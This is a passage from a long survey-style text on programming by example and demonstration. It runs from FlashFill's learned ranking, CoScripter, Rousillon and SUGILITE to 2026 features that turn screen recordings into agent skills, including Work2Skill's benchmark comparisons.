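Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, show why good rankings are hard to write by hand. One Excel user gave "Mr. Roger" as the output for "Roger". More than ten million programs fit this single example, partly because the "r" in "Mr." could be a constant or a copy of a letter in "Roger". A program that copies the last letter would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". Another user gave "M.Sipser" as the output for "Mark Sipser". Here the "M" should be copied from the input, because a program that treats it as a constant would turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson". A fixed preference for constants or for copies gets one of the two cases wrong.

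Gulwani's original ranking favoured short, simple programs. Singh and Gulwani replaced it with one that a computer learned from past tasks. It scores each part of a program by a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the piece, whether its neighbours are constants, and how common that kind of pattern is in practice. For each training task they had five examples. They counted a program as right if it fitted all five and wrong if it fitted one but not the rest, so nobody had to label programs by hand. The weights then had to minimize the sum of

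sign(highest score of a wrong program − highest score of a right program)

which is +1 when a wrong program comes out on top and −1 when a right one does. (The training used a smooth approximation.) The order below the top doesn't matter, and neither does which of the right programs wins, because FlashFill only has to return one that works.

FlashFill's learned ranking was trained on 30 per cent of 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, and tested on the other 123. After one example, FlashFill got 91 of the 123 right with the learned ranking and none with the hand-made one. The average number of examples it needed fell from 4.17 to about 1.5. FlashFill chose from the same set of programs in both cases, so the whole improvement came from better ranking. However, the test tasks came from the same sources as the training tasks, and a ranking that has learned what Excel users usually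 want can still pick the wrong program for someone who wants something unusual.

### Questions that the system chooses

Even a good ranking leaves the user to find the rows where it failed. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned that FlashFill could produce a lot of bad data. He expected most results to be fine, but thought users might not notice the exceptions.

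The version space can help find useful inputs to ask the user about. A system can run all the surviving rules on an input and ask about it only if their outputs differ, because her answer is then certain to eliminate at least one rule. For example, four rules survive after Ada Lovelace and Grace Hopper. All four give "Turing" for "Alan Turing", so asking about that name would waste the user's time. For "Christopher Lee", three give "Lee" and one gives "Christopher", so the answer "Lee" would leave three rules. "Mary Ann Evans" is the best of these names to ask about, because it produces three different outputs and no answer leaves more than two rules.

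Gulwani's prototype used a simple form of this idea. It filled in every cell with the output of the top-ranked program but highlighted the cells where the remaining programs gave different outputs. The user could choose another output or type her own, and the system treated that output as a new example. It did not distinguish between programs that gave the same result on every row of her spreadsheet. This avoids needless questions about a column she will fill in only once, but it would not have caught the rule about the six slashes, which could still fail on next month's list.

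Mayer and colleagues went further and had the system question the user directly. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files after the user highlights a few examples. It takes the top-ranked program, swaps parts of it for the ten best alternatives, and compares the results on the user's file. At the first difference, it prompts the user to choose which text to highlight. For example, when someone was extracting authors from a bibliography, the choices were "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards". The user can also answer that neither is right. Each answer becomes one or more new examples. Because FlashProg stops at the first difference, its question may not be the most informative one, and because it tries only a few alternatives, the correct output may not be among the choices. The user can then give an example instead.

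FlashProg's second way to resolve ambiguity was to describe its program in English and let the user replace parts of it from a menu. Users of an earlier tool had asked to see the programs it produced, but when Microsoft provided this, one expert user found the programs hard to understand.

To compare the two approaches, Mayer and colleagues asked 29 people to extract data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a bioinformatics experiment. Participants used a basic interface, one that added the English descriptions, or one that added the questions. Both additions significantly reduced errors, and neither affected how long people took. To the authors' surprise, participants slightly preferred the questions. The authors suggest this is because the questions appeared automatically, whereas people had to notice a mistake before they could use the descriptions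 to fix it.

The result is encouraging, but the authors counted errors only at places in the files that they had chosen as needing attention, which favoured the new features. The study is therefore better evidence about errors at known trouble spots than about the overall error rate. All but one participant had some programming experience, although the authors hoped to help people who had none.

The same method would work for the employee's expense reports. The three category rules that fit her taxi receipt disagree on a lunch receipt, so an agent could ask her about one before filing it. For a 410-euro taxi ride, only the rule with the 200-euro limit gives a different answer. Nothing in her recording suggests that rule, so an agent might not have it among its candidates. It would then find no disagreement and would not ask.

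### What language models changed

FlashFill's small language lets it be fast and thorough but also limits what it can do. A language model can write programs in Python, which can express any computation, and can use facts about the world from its training. Given "New York" for "NY" and "California" for "CA", one such model wrote a program containing a table of American states.

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested how well language models infer a rule from examples without any description of the task in words. They gave the model the examples, had it write many programs, discarded those that contradicted the examples, and returned one of the rest at random. They found that models did poorly without special training, so they started from a small set of problems in each field (50 for transforming lists of numbers, for example, and 200 for drawing shapes),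 had a language model write many more programs and inputs in the same style, and ran the programs to get the correct outputs. They used the results to train DeepSeekCoder, an open model, to produce the program from the examples.

On a difficult set of text-editing problems, their largest trained model returned a program that was right on all the test inputs for 82 per cent of the problems, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill as shipped in Excel for Mac. FlashFill++, a successor to FlashFill, can find a correct program for nearly all of these problems, so the comparison doesn't show that language models had overtaken the older approach altogether. However, its developers did not report how often it would rank a correct program first. The language model also had a ranking problem. It wrote at least one correct program for 88 per cent of the problems, but for 6 per cent of all the problems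 it wrote a correct program and returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples.

The trained model almost never wrote a correct program on the first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes per problem on a graphics processor. The examples did guide these attempts, since the number needed depended much more on the probability the model gave the solution after seeing the examples than on how common the solution was in its training data.

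Sampling programs in this way also gives up one advantage of a version space. FlashFill's version space contains every program of the kind it considers that fits the examples, so if they all agree on a cell, no other program of that kind can fit the examples and disagree. A hundred programs sampled from a language model may all agree even though another program, which the model didn't sample, fits the examples and gives a different output. A system could still use disagreements within the sample to choose its questions, but it couldn't treat agreement as proof that only one output is consistent with the examples.

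Li and Ellis also found that their models did worse on problems unlike those they had trained on. A smaller version of the text-editing model solved 76 per cent of the difficult problems when its training had started from other problems in the same collection, but 59 per cent when it had started from a different and generally easier collection. Older symbolic methods don't have this weakness, because within their own languages they make no statistical assumptions about which problems will come up. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), which uses language models to work out sound laws (the regular changes that turn the words of an older language into those of a later one), cites the same limitation. These results come from models that are now well out of date, so the percentages don't show what a 2026 model could do without special training.

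Li and Ellis reduced the loss by running the model on new problems that had examples but no solutions. Whenever it found a program that fitted the examples, they used that program to generate more training data of the same kind and trained the model again. This method could suit a company with thousands of its own spreadsheet problems, but a user with one oddly formatted column has no other problems to train it on.

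## Recorded web and phone tasks before language-model agents

SMARTedit and Peridot ran in software that their designers had written. When researchers began recording tasks on ordinary websites and phone apps, they no longer controlled the interface. A website's owner can move a button, rename it or hide it behind a new menu without warning the people who have recorded tasks there. So before a system can apply any rule it has inferred, it has to find the right button again on a page that may have changed.

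### Finding a control again

A web browser represents each page as a tree of elements, such as forms, links and buttons, most of which contain some text. A recorder can therefore identify the "Submit" button in the expense system in several ways that don't rely on its screen position, and each fails after a different kind of change to the page.

| What the recording stores | A change that breaks it |
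| --- | --- |
| Its position on the screen | A new banner pushes the form down |
| Its place in the page's tree (the second button in the form) | A developer adds a "Save draft" button in front of it |
| Its label, "Submit" | The company renames it "Send for approval" |

A recorder can also store several features and later choose the control that has most of them. Each control e on the new page gets a score:

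score(e) = sum of wₖ over all features k that e shares with the recorded button

Here wₖ is the weight of feature k. If the company renames the button but leaves it in the same place in the form, it keeps two of the three features and probably still wins. The system also needs a minimum score. Without one, it will click the closest match even when the right button has gone. If the minimum is too high, harmless changes will stop it. (Some later agents have a vision model look for the button in a screenshot when the recorded features no longer match.)

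### CoScripter: steps that people can read

CoScripter, which IBM researchers first called Koala, was a Firefox plug-in that recorded each action as a line of near-English and identified controls mainly by their labels. Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, printed a seven-step script for updating a Facebook status, with lines such as 'click the "Profile" link'. The fourth step originally named a "Password" button and was corrected to name the "Login" button, a repair that anyone who could read the line could make.

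To run a script, CoScripter interpreted each line against the page that was open at the time. It required no exact syntax, so people could edit scripts like ordinary text. It saved scripts to a company wiki, where colleagues could run or change them unless the author had marked them private. Leshed, Haber and colleagues (2008), in *CoScripter*, describe two ways a script could vary between uses. Each user had a personal database of names and values, which CoScripter initially filled from the staff directory. If a user typed one of those values while recording, such as her phone number, the script stored its name instead. When a colleague ran the script, CoScripter entered the colleague's number. CoScripter also paused at any step containing the word "you" so the user could do that step manually, for example by entering a password.

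Neither feature would automatically turn the employee's taxi ride into a general procedure. Her staff record doesn't contain 38 euros or 14 March, so the script would keep both as fixed text. She could rewrite those lines as "you" steps, but she would then have to type the amount and date herself.

Many people wanted such a tool. Leshed and colleagues first interviewed 18 employees of a large company, and 14 of them brought up its online expense system. They then made CoScripter available there in November 2006 and studied its use for more than ten months. Of the 601 people who tried it, 54 were active users at the time of the analysis, meaning they had run scripts at least five times, had used it for at least a week, and had used it within the past two months. Another 43 had once been active users but had stopped. The other 504 never became regular users.

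Leshed and colleagues were impressed that 54 people had chosen to make CoScripter part of their work. Some relied on it. One man had it send a page through an online paging tool 36 times a week, including at night, and another used it to fill in the same registration form 20 to 30 times a day. But most people who tried it found no lasting use for it. When the researchers emailed those who had stopped, 23 gave reasons related to the tool. Ten said it was unreliable, seven that they had too few suitable tasks, and five that they needed features it lacked, most often parameters, loops and branches.

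The reliability problems came partly from the loose syntax that made scripts easy to write. One user's script included an instruction to click the "Health" link, and on a page without that link, CoScripter clicked a different one and continued. Another script stopped because it could not find a text box, a failure that was easy to notice. Leshed and colleagues add that websites worsened the problems by changing or removing links and controls.

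Users often ran each other's scripts but rarely helped improve them. More than three quarters of users ran scripts someone else had written, but people edited, rated, tagged or commented on fewer than a tenth of the scripts. A communications manager spent two to three hours making his scripts work for a department of 7,000 people. Another user accidentally erased a public script and found out only when the interviewer mentioned it.

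The readable text had uses besides automation. One manager recorded tasks in CoScripter and pasted the steps into emails to colleagues, none of whom had the tool. He also ran two of his own scripts step by step until he knew them by heart, and then stopped using them.

### Rousillon: one row becomes a nested loop

CoScripter could repeat a task but had no loops, which are most of what researchers need to collect data from websites. Chasins, Barman and colleagues write in *Browser Record and Replay as a Building Block for End-User Web Automation Tools* that building a tool for these researchers requires a way to find the lists on a page and a way to record and replay a person's actions. Rousillon, a Chrome extension that Chasins and colleagues presented in 2018, combines the two.

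Suppose a sociologist wants every rental listing in a city, from a website that has a page for each neighbourhood and a page for each listing. She demonstrates only the first row of her table. She opens the first neighbourhood, opens its first listing, and selects the address and the rent. A tool called Ringer records these actions as a script without loops. Rousillon then generalizes the script into a program in Helena, a language for web automation, that does roughly this:

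```
for each neighbourhood in the list
    open its page
    for each listing on that page
        open the listing
        add a row: neighbourhood, address, rent
```

If there are 20 neighbourhoods with 30 listings each, the user demonstrates one row and Rousillon produces 600. Eager could not handle nested loops, and neither could most of the students who tried SMARTedit. Rousillon needs less from the user because the page supplies the other examples. The link she clicked is in a visible list of similar links, so Rousillon can work out what comes next without watching her click a second one.

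The program still has to find each link when it runs. Ringer's scripts act on a page as a user would, and *Ringer* (2016) credits this with making them more robust when pages change. Helena's project site, *Web Automation for End Users*, describes the scripts as designed to repeat an interaction even after a page's structure and contents have changed, but this description includes no failure rate.

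Chasins's dissertation, *Democratizing Web Automation*, reports that people who could not program wrote Helena programs in 10 minutes, while programmers who attempted the same task ran out of time after an hour. This gap suggests that Rousillon removes most of the difficulty of collecting this kind of data, since programmers otherwise have to work out how a website is built before they can write a script for it. But the result is weak evidence about tasks other than collecting tables, such as filing expenses. It also measures only how fast people wrote programs, and users have to check the data too. Krosnick and Oney, who built a rival tool called ScrapeViz, note that users can struggle to tell exactly what a scraper has inferred and whether its data is correct, especially when it visits many pages. For example, if a neighbourhood page has a short list of "featured" rentals above the full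 one, a program that follows the wrong list can still produce a tidy table.

### SUGILITE and PUMICE: a command and a demonstration together

SUGILITE, a system for Android phones, looks for parameters in what the user says rather than in the lists on a page, as Rousillon does. Li, Azaria and Myers (2017) built SUGILITE on Android's accessibility interface, which gives other software access to an app's accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls on the screen with their names and roles. SUGILITE could therefore record and operate apps without any support from their developers.

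Suppose a user says "order a cup of Iced Cappuccino". SUGILITE doesn't know how, so she shows it in the Starbucks app. Simplified to three taps, her demonstration might give this script:

| What she taps | Is it in her command? | What the script stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Menu" | No | Tap "Menu" |
| "Iced Cappuccino" | Yes | Tap the drink named in the command |
| "Check out" | No | Tap "Check out" |

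SUGILITE identifies the drink as a parameter by matching words in the user's command to words on the screen. The taps alone would not show that the drink can vary, because a user who always wants an iced cappuccino would make the same ones. SUGILITE can also use the app's structure to find other values for the parameter, as Li, Mitchell and Myers explain in *Interactive Task Learning from GUI-Grounded Natural Language Instructions and Demonstrations*. If "Hot Chocolate" appears in the same menu, the user can ask for one next time without giving a second demonstration.

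The method works only for values that the employee mentions and that have a label on the screen. If she says "file my 38-euro taxi receipt", the system can identify the amount as a parameter, but not the date. It also can't match her words to an icon that has no text label.

PUMICE, a later system from the same group, handles commands that contain a condition. Its designers had found that people often use vague concepts when they instruct an agent in ordinary language, especially in conditions. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *PUMICE*, illustrate their approach with the command "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino." No button on the phone corresponds to "hot", so PUMICE asks the user to explain it. She might say that it is hot when the temperature is above 30 degrees. PUMICE then needs to know where to find the temperature, and she can open a weather app and point to the number.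 If it also doesn't know how to order the drink, she demonstrates that too. The finished rule would be:

if temperature now > 30, then order(Iced Cappuccino)

PUMICE keeps breaking an unclear concept into smaller parts until it reaches something it can already handle or something the user can demonstrate. It can reuse what she teaches it. Her one command teaches it to look up the temperature and to order any of the shop's drinks.

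With PUMICE, the employee could say "if the expense is large, ask my manager first" and explain that "large" means more than 200 euros. But PUMICE only prompts her to explain concepts in her command, so "file this receipt" would not lead to a question about the limit.

### Robotic process automation

Companies use recorded and scripted interface steps on a larger scale under the name robotic process automation (RPA). The "robot" is a program that operates applications through the same screens employees use, for instance to copy orders from a website into an accounting system. This lets a company connect two systems that cannot otherwise exchange data, without rebuilding either.

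*WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls robotic process automation (RPA) a main driver of companies' move to digital processes, but says that RPA robots are still technically very demanding to build, especially for non-experts. SmallStar's users were adding loops by hand in 1984, and *WebRobot* notes that record-and-replay products such as iMacros still require considerable manual work, including adding loops.

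A robot needs upkeep after it starts running because it depends on screens that other people maintain. Suppose a company has 100 robots that each use three applications, and each application changes twice a year in a way that breaks the robots using it. The company then has to make 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 repairs a year, even if every robot worked perfectly when it was built. The repairs come in bursts, since one redesign of the accounting system breaks every robot that uses it at once.

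The CoScripter study documents failures caused by changed web pages on a small scale, in a research tool whose users could often see a script go wrong. Leshed and colleagues did not count these failures, so their study gives no basis for estimating how much a company with hundreds of robots would spend on repairs. It does suggest that some failures would be hard to find. A robot that stops at a missing text box leaves a clear trace, but one that clicks the wrong link and carries on may not, and nobody is watching when it runs overnight.

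### Lau's account of why these systems fail

Lau, who worked on both SMARTedit and CoScripter, examined why such systems failed in an IBM report, *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), which *AI Magazine* published the next year as *Why Programming-By-Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009). She argued that poor usability was a critical barrier, in addition to problems with accuracy. Besides those two systems, she discussed Sheepdog, which learned to repair the settings of Windows computers from recordings of several experts. Sheepdog represented a procedure as a network of states, and the probability of moving from one state to another depended on what was on the screen. Her evidence comes from user studies and informal feedback on these three systems, so it is more useful for explaining what bothered their users than for showing what would have persuaded other people to use them.

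Her first recommendation is that a system should detect its own failures and fail gracefully. In SMARTedit, one mistaken example emptied the version space and the user had to start again, a case that FlashFill later handled better. CoScripter's failures were harder to spot because it could go wrong halfway through a script and still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice. Longer scripts are more likely to go wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, a script of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98 per cent per step, that is about 87 per cent for the seven-step Facebook script and 55 per cent for a script of 30 steps.

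Lau also wanted users to be able to correct a system without retraining it. Sheepdog's users had to record another demonstration to change a procedure, and SMARTedit's users complained that they couldn't edit its guesses directly. CoScripter's users could fix simple mistakes, like the misnamed Facebook button, by editing the script's text. Helena also has an editor, but *WebRobot* reports that Helena's wrong programs were not always easy to correct with the features provided. That judgment comes from the makers of a competing tool, but it is plausible because a user who can edit a nested loop still has to work out which line is wrong.

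A related recommendation is to show people a model they can understand, so that they can trust it. SMARTedit displayed "set the CharWeight to 1" for making text bold. Sheepdog showed users nothing, and system administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that 99 per cent accuracy isn't enough if the other 1 per cent can be destructive. CoScripter was designed to be readable for this reason, and the manager who emailed its steps to colleagues shows that it succeeded. But readability wasn't enough in the "Health" case, where the line in the script was clear but the user couldn't tell from it that CoScripter would click something else. Users need to see what a step is supposed to do and also which control the system has chosen, which Eager highlighted in green.

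The argument for partial automation is that users know things the system doesn't. Early versions of Sheepdog treated everything on the screen as part of the task and failed if an instant message popped up. CoScripter's "you" steps let people do some of the work themselves, but three of the lapsed users had trouble coordinating their turns with the system's, and some regular users wanted scripts to resume automatically after they had typed something. A system that hands control back to the user therefore also has to recognize when the user has finished.

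Finally, Lau asks designers to compare what automation saves with what it costs. Some CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the task. If a task takes t minutes by hand and s minutes to supervise, and teaching and repairs take T and R minutes in total, automation saves time after n uses only if

n > (T + R) / (t − s)

Suppose the employee takes one minute to file an expense. She spends ten minutes teaching a system to do it, and then 15 seconds checking each entry. She starts to save time with the 14th expense, or with the 27th if the website is redesigned and she has to spend another ten minutes on it. Rousillon does well by this measure because one demonstration can produce hundreds of rows. The script that sent 36 pages a week also did well. Most office tasks fall between the expense form and the rental listings, which may be why seven of CoScripter's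 lapsed users said they didn't have enough work for it.

CoScripter's survey only partly supports Lau's emphasis on usability. The most common complaint was that CoScripter didn't work reliably, and several people needed loops or branches, which it lacked and which presenting its scripts better would not have supplied. Chasins's dissertation gives a more technical explanation, that web pages became too complex for tools to produce the necessary programs from demonstrations alone. Her remedy was to let people express what they wanted in other ways when that was easier than demonstrating it.

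## Turning a screen recording into written instructions for an agent

CoScripter wrote one readable line for each action and left the user to generalize the script by hand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released features that pass a screen recording to a language model, which drafts a skill meant to cover cases the user did not record. The user can still read and edit the skill, but the model now makes most of the guesses about what should change between uses.

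### Recording features from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes (2026) introduced Record & Replay on 18 June as a Mac feature of Codex, the company's agent app. The feature requires computer use to be switched on, and it was not available at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. OpenAI has since added it to ChatGPT Work, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*.

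The user approves a request to record, does the task and stops the recording. Codex then drafts a skill that lists the steps, the inputs the user must supply, when to use it and how to check that the task succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* calls this an "inspectable, editable skill".

Next month the employee starts a new conversation, asks Codex to use the skill and supplies the new receipt. Codex reads the skill as context rather than replaying the recorded actions, despite the feature's name. It can finish the job with whatever tools it has, which OpenAI says may include browser actions and plugins, so it might file the expense without clicking anything she clicked. This is one reason the skill has to describe a correctly filed expense, since a list of her clicks would be little help to an agent that uses a plugin.

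Anthropic's version, Record a skill, followed in July, when *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported that it was reaching Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Anthropic has since extended it to the Ultra plan, but it still runs only in the Cowork part of Claude's Mac app. The user sends Claude a recording of her screen, clicks, typing and voice, which can last about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a skill, which she can read before saving.

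If the recording overlaps with a skill the employee already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of a new one. For example, if she records the lunch receipt a few weeks after the taxi receipt, Claude might replace "set the category to Travel" with a rule about the type of merchant. A version space would drop any rule that contradicted the first recording. Claude's revision has no check that strict, so whether the skill still handles taxis correctly depends on the model's judgement and on how carefully she reads the proposal.

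The screen can't show everything the agent needs to know, and the companies collect the rest at different times. Before the recording, OpenAI asks for the user's goal and any inputs that might vary. Afterward, it asks for hidden preferences, such as naming conventions and default values. Anthropic relies more on what people say while they record. Halbert found in the 1980s that making users choose data descriptions during a recording distracted them, but speaking may be less distracting because users can keep clicking while they talk.

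### From mouse movements to named actions

The companies' guides explain what the user does but say little about how the software turns a minute of video into a page of text. Published research systems show more of the process. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that films the full screen at 30 frames per second and logs mouse and keyboard events with their times. The employee's one-minute recording would contain 1,800 frames, and each of her clicks would add at least two lines to the log, one for pressing the mouse button and one for releasing it.

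ShowUI-Aloha first cleans this log. It merges consecutive keystrokes into one typing action, combines a mouse press, movement and release into a drag, and removes the stray single click that appears before a double click. It also applies backspaces, so if the employee types 39, deletes the 9 and types 8, the cleaned log contains a single action, typing 38.

A cleaned click is still only a pair of coordinates, such as (612, 540), so the system has to work out what the user clicked. ShowUI-Aloha takes two pictures for each action, one of the full screen and one zoomed in on the spot, and marks the click with a semi-transparent red X. A model that can read images then receives both pictures and the recent actions. It describes what is visible, what the user seems to intend, what the user did and what should happen next. The log can also fill gaps in the pictures. In one of the paper's examples,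 the picture shows only "gi" in a search bar because the user was still typing, but the log contains the whole word, and the model correctly describes the action as typing "GITHUB".

*Work2Skill* (2026) argues that without the accessibility tree, a system depends on the model to recognize each control by sight. Its recorder also looks up the clicked point in the tree when one is available. A click on "Submit" falls inside the window, the form and the button, so the recorder gives priority to interactive controls over passive ones and small controls over large ones. The recorded action then includes a label like "push button - Submit".

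This lookup is harder for controls that disappear. When the employee picks "Travel", the category menu closes, and a copy of the tree made a moment later no longer contains that option. By default, the recorder copies the tree only every two seconds. To fill such gaps, it can take the control's name from the nearest accessibility event within three seconds, such as a notice that a selection changed. The paper calls these matches heuristic, and one could be wrong if she clicked two controls in quick succession. Some applications also provide little accessibility information, which leaves the pictures as the only evidence.

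The recorder also has to decide when to save a still image. An image from the instant she clicks "Submit" shows the filled-in form, but the proof that the expense went through is on the next page. Work2Skill's recorder can therefore wait after an action until the screen stops changing. If the page is still loading when the wait times out, the recorder either saves the image and flags it for review or saves nothing. Otherwise, an agent might treat a half-loaded page as the normal result and write the wrong completion check into the skill.

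### Separating what changes from what stays the same

The system now has a list of named actions, much like a CoScripter script. To turn the expense recording into a skill, it has to identify which details apply only to this taxi ride.

| In the recording | What the skill should say | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She uploads taxi-14-march.pdf | Upload the receipt for this expense | Her request, if she said that the file varies |
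| She types 38 | Enter the total on the receipt | The receipt, if she had it open |
| She picks "Travel" | Choose the category that fits the purchase | None in the recording |
| She clicks "Submit" and a confirmation appears | Submit, then check for the confirmation | The last image |
| (Nothing) | Get a manager's approval above 200 euros | Only what she says or writes |

In Work2Skill, an agent makes these decisions with the written instruction for the task beside it, so it can compare her words with her actions, as SUGILITE did. It also follows a policy for writing skills. The policy tells it to replace inputs from the demonstration with descriptions, to refer to controls by their meaning, and to keep any selection rules, calculations, required order and conditions for stopping. If the recording leaves something uncertain, the agent has to write a check that the executing agent can make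 on the screen, or else state the limitation openly. For the expense recording, a good draft might look like this:

```
name: file-expense
description: File a receipt in the company expense system.

Needs: the receipt file.
1. Choose "New expense" and upload the receipt.
2. Enter the total and the date printed on the receipt.
3. Choose the category that fits the purchase. The recording
   shows only a taxi, filed under "Travel".
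4. Check that the file, total, date and category are still there.
5. Choose "Submit".
Done when: the confirmation page shows the right total.
```

The third step identifies what the recording left unclear, and the employee can clarify it with one sentence about lunches. But nothing in the draft would remind her of the spending limit, because the policy can only make the agent record uncertainties it has noticed.

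Before Work2Skill accepts a skill, a program checks that the agent read the task instruction, that the file has the right structure and that the agent reread each skill after its last change. It also warns about fixed coordinates, timestamps and file locations, which are often leftovers from the demonstration. The program can't verify that the instructions are correct, and the agent does not try the skill out, so the skill is first tested when another agent uses it.

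### Fixed pipelines and returning to the recording

ShowUI-Aloha processes a recording in a fixed order. It cleans the log, marks the pictures and then describes the actions. Demo2Tutorial, which Bai and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in June 2026, turns demonstrations into software tutorials with text and pictures. *Work2Skill* describes Demo2Tutorial as another fixed pipeline, which interprets each action from screenshots taken before and after it.

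A fixed order is simple, but the system has to choose its evidence before it's clear what the instructions will need. Suppose the employee's category menu resets when she changes the date, and she picks "Travel" again without comment. A system that describes the actions one by one may list the same choice twice without the reason. The frames between the two clicks show the reset, but a small set of saved pictures can easily miss it. Loading all 1,800 frames would avoid the problem but fill the model's context with nearly identical images.

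Work2Skill's agent instead decides what to look at while it writes. It starts with the task instruction and the policy, and must inspect pictures from the beginning, the end and the critical moments of the recording. After that, it can choose to read the action log, open up to 20 pictures at once, sample a stretch of video or request the frame at a particular millisecond. By default, a video sample has one frame every five seconds and at most twelve frames, about enough to cover the expense recording once. If the agent drafts "choose the category" and notices that the log contains two such choices, it can go back to the video between them and add a step that rechecks the field.

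The executing agent never sees the recording, so any information the skill leaves out is lost. In UI-Mate, by contrast, the agent keeps a view of the recorded workflow while it works.

### How much the skills helped

Work2Skill's developers collected demonstrations for 350 benchmark tasks. 64 came from MyPCBench, a set of office and everyday tasks that depend on one person's files and accounts, and 286 came from OSWorld-Verified, which covers more general work in desktop and web applications. The recordings total about eight and a half hours and average 32 to 35 actions each. The developers left out OSWorld tasks that nobody could complete and discarded recordings that skipped a key operation or ended in the wrong state, so ordinary users' recordings are likely to be messier.

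The experiment used four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model wrote skills from the recordings, then did the same tasks with its own skills added to its system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts. For comparison, the models also did the tasks in three other setups: without a skill, with ShowUI-Aloha's action descriptions, and with the text of Demo2Tutorial's tutorials. The table shows average scores out of 100, including partial credit.

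| Benchmark and model | No skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 77.48 | 75.25 | 85.27 |
| MyPCBench, Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 79.27 | 81.28 | 86.20 |
| MyPCBench, Qwen3.5-35B | 38.38 | 37.69 | 40.61 | 44.56 |
| MyPCBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 26.61 | 27.75 | 34.11 |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.5 | 74.47 | 72.57 | 80.32 | 81.97 |
| OSWorld, Opus 4.8 | 79.23 | 78.91 | 80.66 | 82.34 |
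| OSWorld, Qwen3.5-35B | 32.52 | 31.08 | 33.93 | 36.36 |
| OSWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 27.48 | 24.81 | 26.45 | 33.41 |

Work2Skill's skills raised the average score by 4.67–10.54 points on MyPCBench and 3.11–7.50 points on OSWorld. The share of tasks completed in full rose by 6.25–25 percentage points on MyPCBench and 1.40–7.69 on OSWorld. GPT-5.5 benefited most, completing 31 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks with skills and 15 without.

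Opus 4.8 gained the fewest points on both benchmarks, but it also started with the highest scores and so had less room to improve. On MyPCBench it gained about a quarter of the points it had been missing, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for the Qwen models. On OSWorld its skills helped it complete only four more tasks out of 286, a small gain for the work of recording them all. A stronger model might gain even less on general tasks it can already work out for itself.

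Guidance from a demonstration can also make an agent worse. With ShowUI-Aloha's descriptions, Opus 4.8's success rate on MyPCBench fell from 42.19 to 34.38 per cent (from 27 tasks to 22). All four models scored lower on OSWorld with the descriptions than with no guidance. Opus 4.8 also took fewer steps with the descriptions on both benchmarks. It may have followed the recorded actions and stopped when they ran out, although the task required more.

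*Work2Skill* examines a similar case in detail, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to book a restaurant table for ten, look into three fallback restaurants before confirming, and save two favourites. With guidance from ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial, the agent booked the table but left the fallbacks, the favourites and the final checks incomplete, and scored 55 out of 100. It met all eight requirements with the skill from Work2Skill, which told it to deal with the fallbacks before confirming and to recheck fields that might reset when it moved between pages. One booking chosen by the system's developers can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a skill needs dependencies and completion checks as well as a list of actions.

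These comparisons don't fairly test ShowUI-Aloha as a whole, because *Work2Skill* replaced its planner and executor with a block of text so that every method ran under the same conditions. For the same reason, it removed the pictures from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials. Zhang and colleagues tested the complete ShowUI-Aloha system on 361 tasks in the style of OSWorld and reported a higher success rate than existing agents. People use skills with agents that someone else built, and the *Work2Skill* results are better evidence of which text helps in that case.

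Writing better skills also took more tokens (the fragments of text and images that a model processes). On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 used about 335,000 tokens per skill with Work2Skill's method, roughly twice as many as with either fixed pipeline. The employee would pay for these tokens once per skill. With the skills, GPT-5.5 also took more steps per task, averaging 47 instead of 41, while Opus 4.8 took fewer.

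### Changed tasks and different models

So far the agents had repeated the same tasks that people had demonstrated, so a skill could have helped just by recording details of the right answer. Work2Skill tested for this with a variant of each MyPCBench task in the same application. In one, the agent had to book a flight to a different destination, on a different date and with a different seat preference. The agents used their original skills without a new demonstration.

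The skills still raised average scores, by 3.93 to 8.64 points, and Opus 4.8 again gained the least. GPT-5.5 completed 30 of the 64 variants, nearly as many as the 31 original tasks it had completed with the same skills. This is good evidence that the skills contained more than copied answers. Because the variants kept the same applications, the evidence applies to changes like the employee's next taxi receipt, but not to a redesigned expense system.

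Some of the individual gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gained 6.25 percentage points on the variants, or four tasks out of 64, while a success rate near 50 per cent on 64 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. The consistency of the gains is more convincing, because average scores rose for all four models on MyPCBench, its variants and OSWorld, which would be unlikely if the skills made no difference.

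Another experiment on MyPCBench separated the model that writes a skill from the model that follows it, and tested GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B in both roles.

| Who wrote the skill | Score when GPT-5.5 follows it | Score when Qwen3.5-9B follows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 74.73 | 24.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.81 | 34.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.27 | 36.66 |

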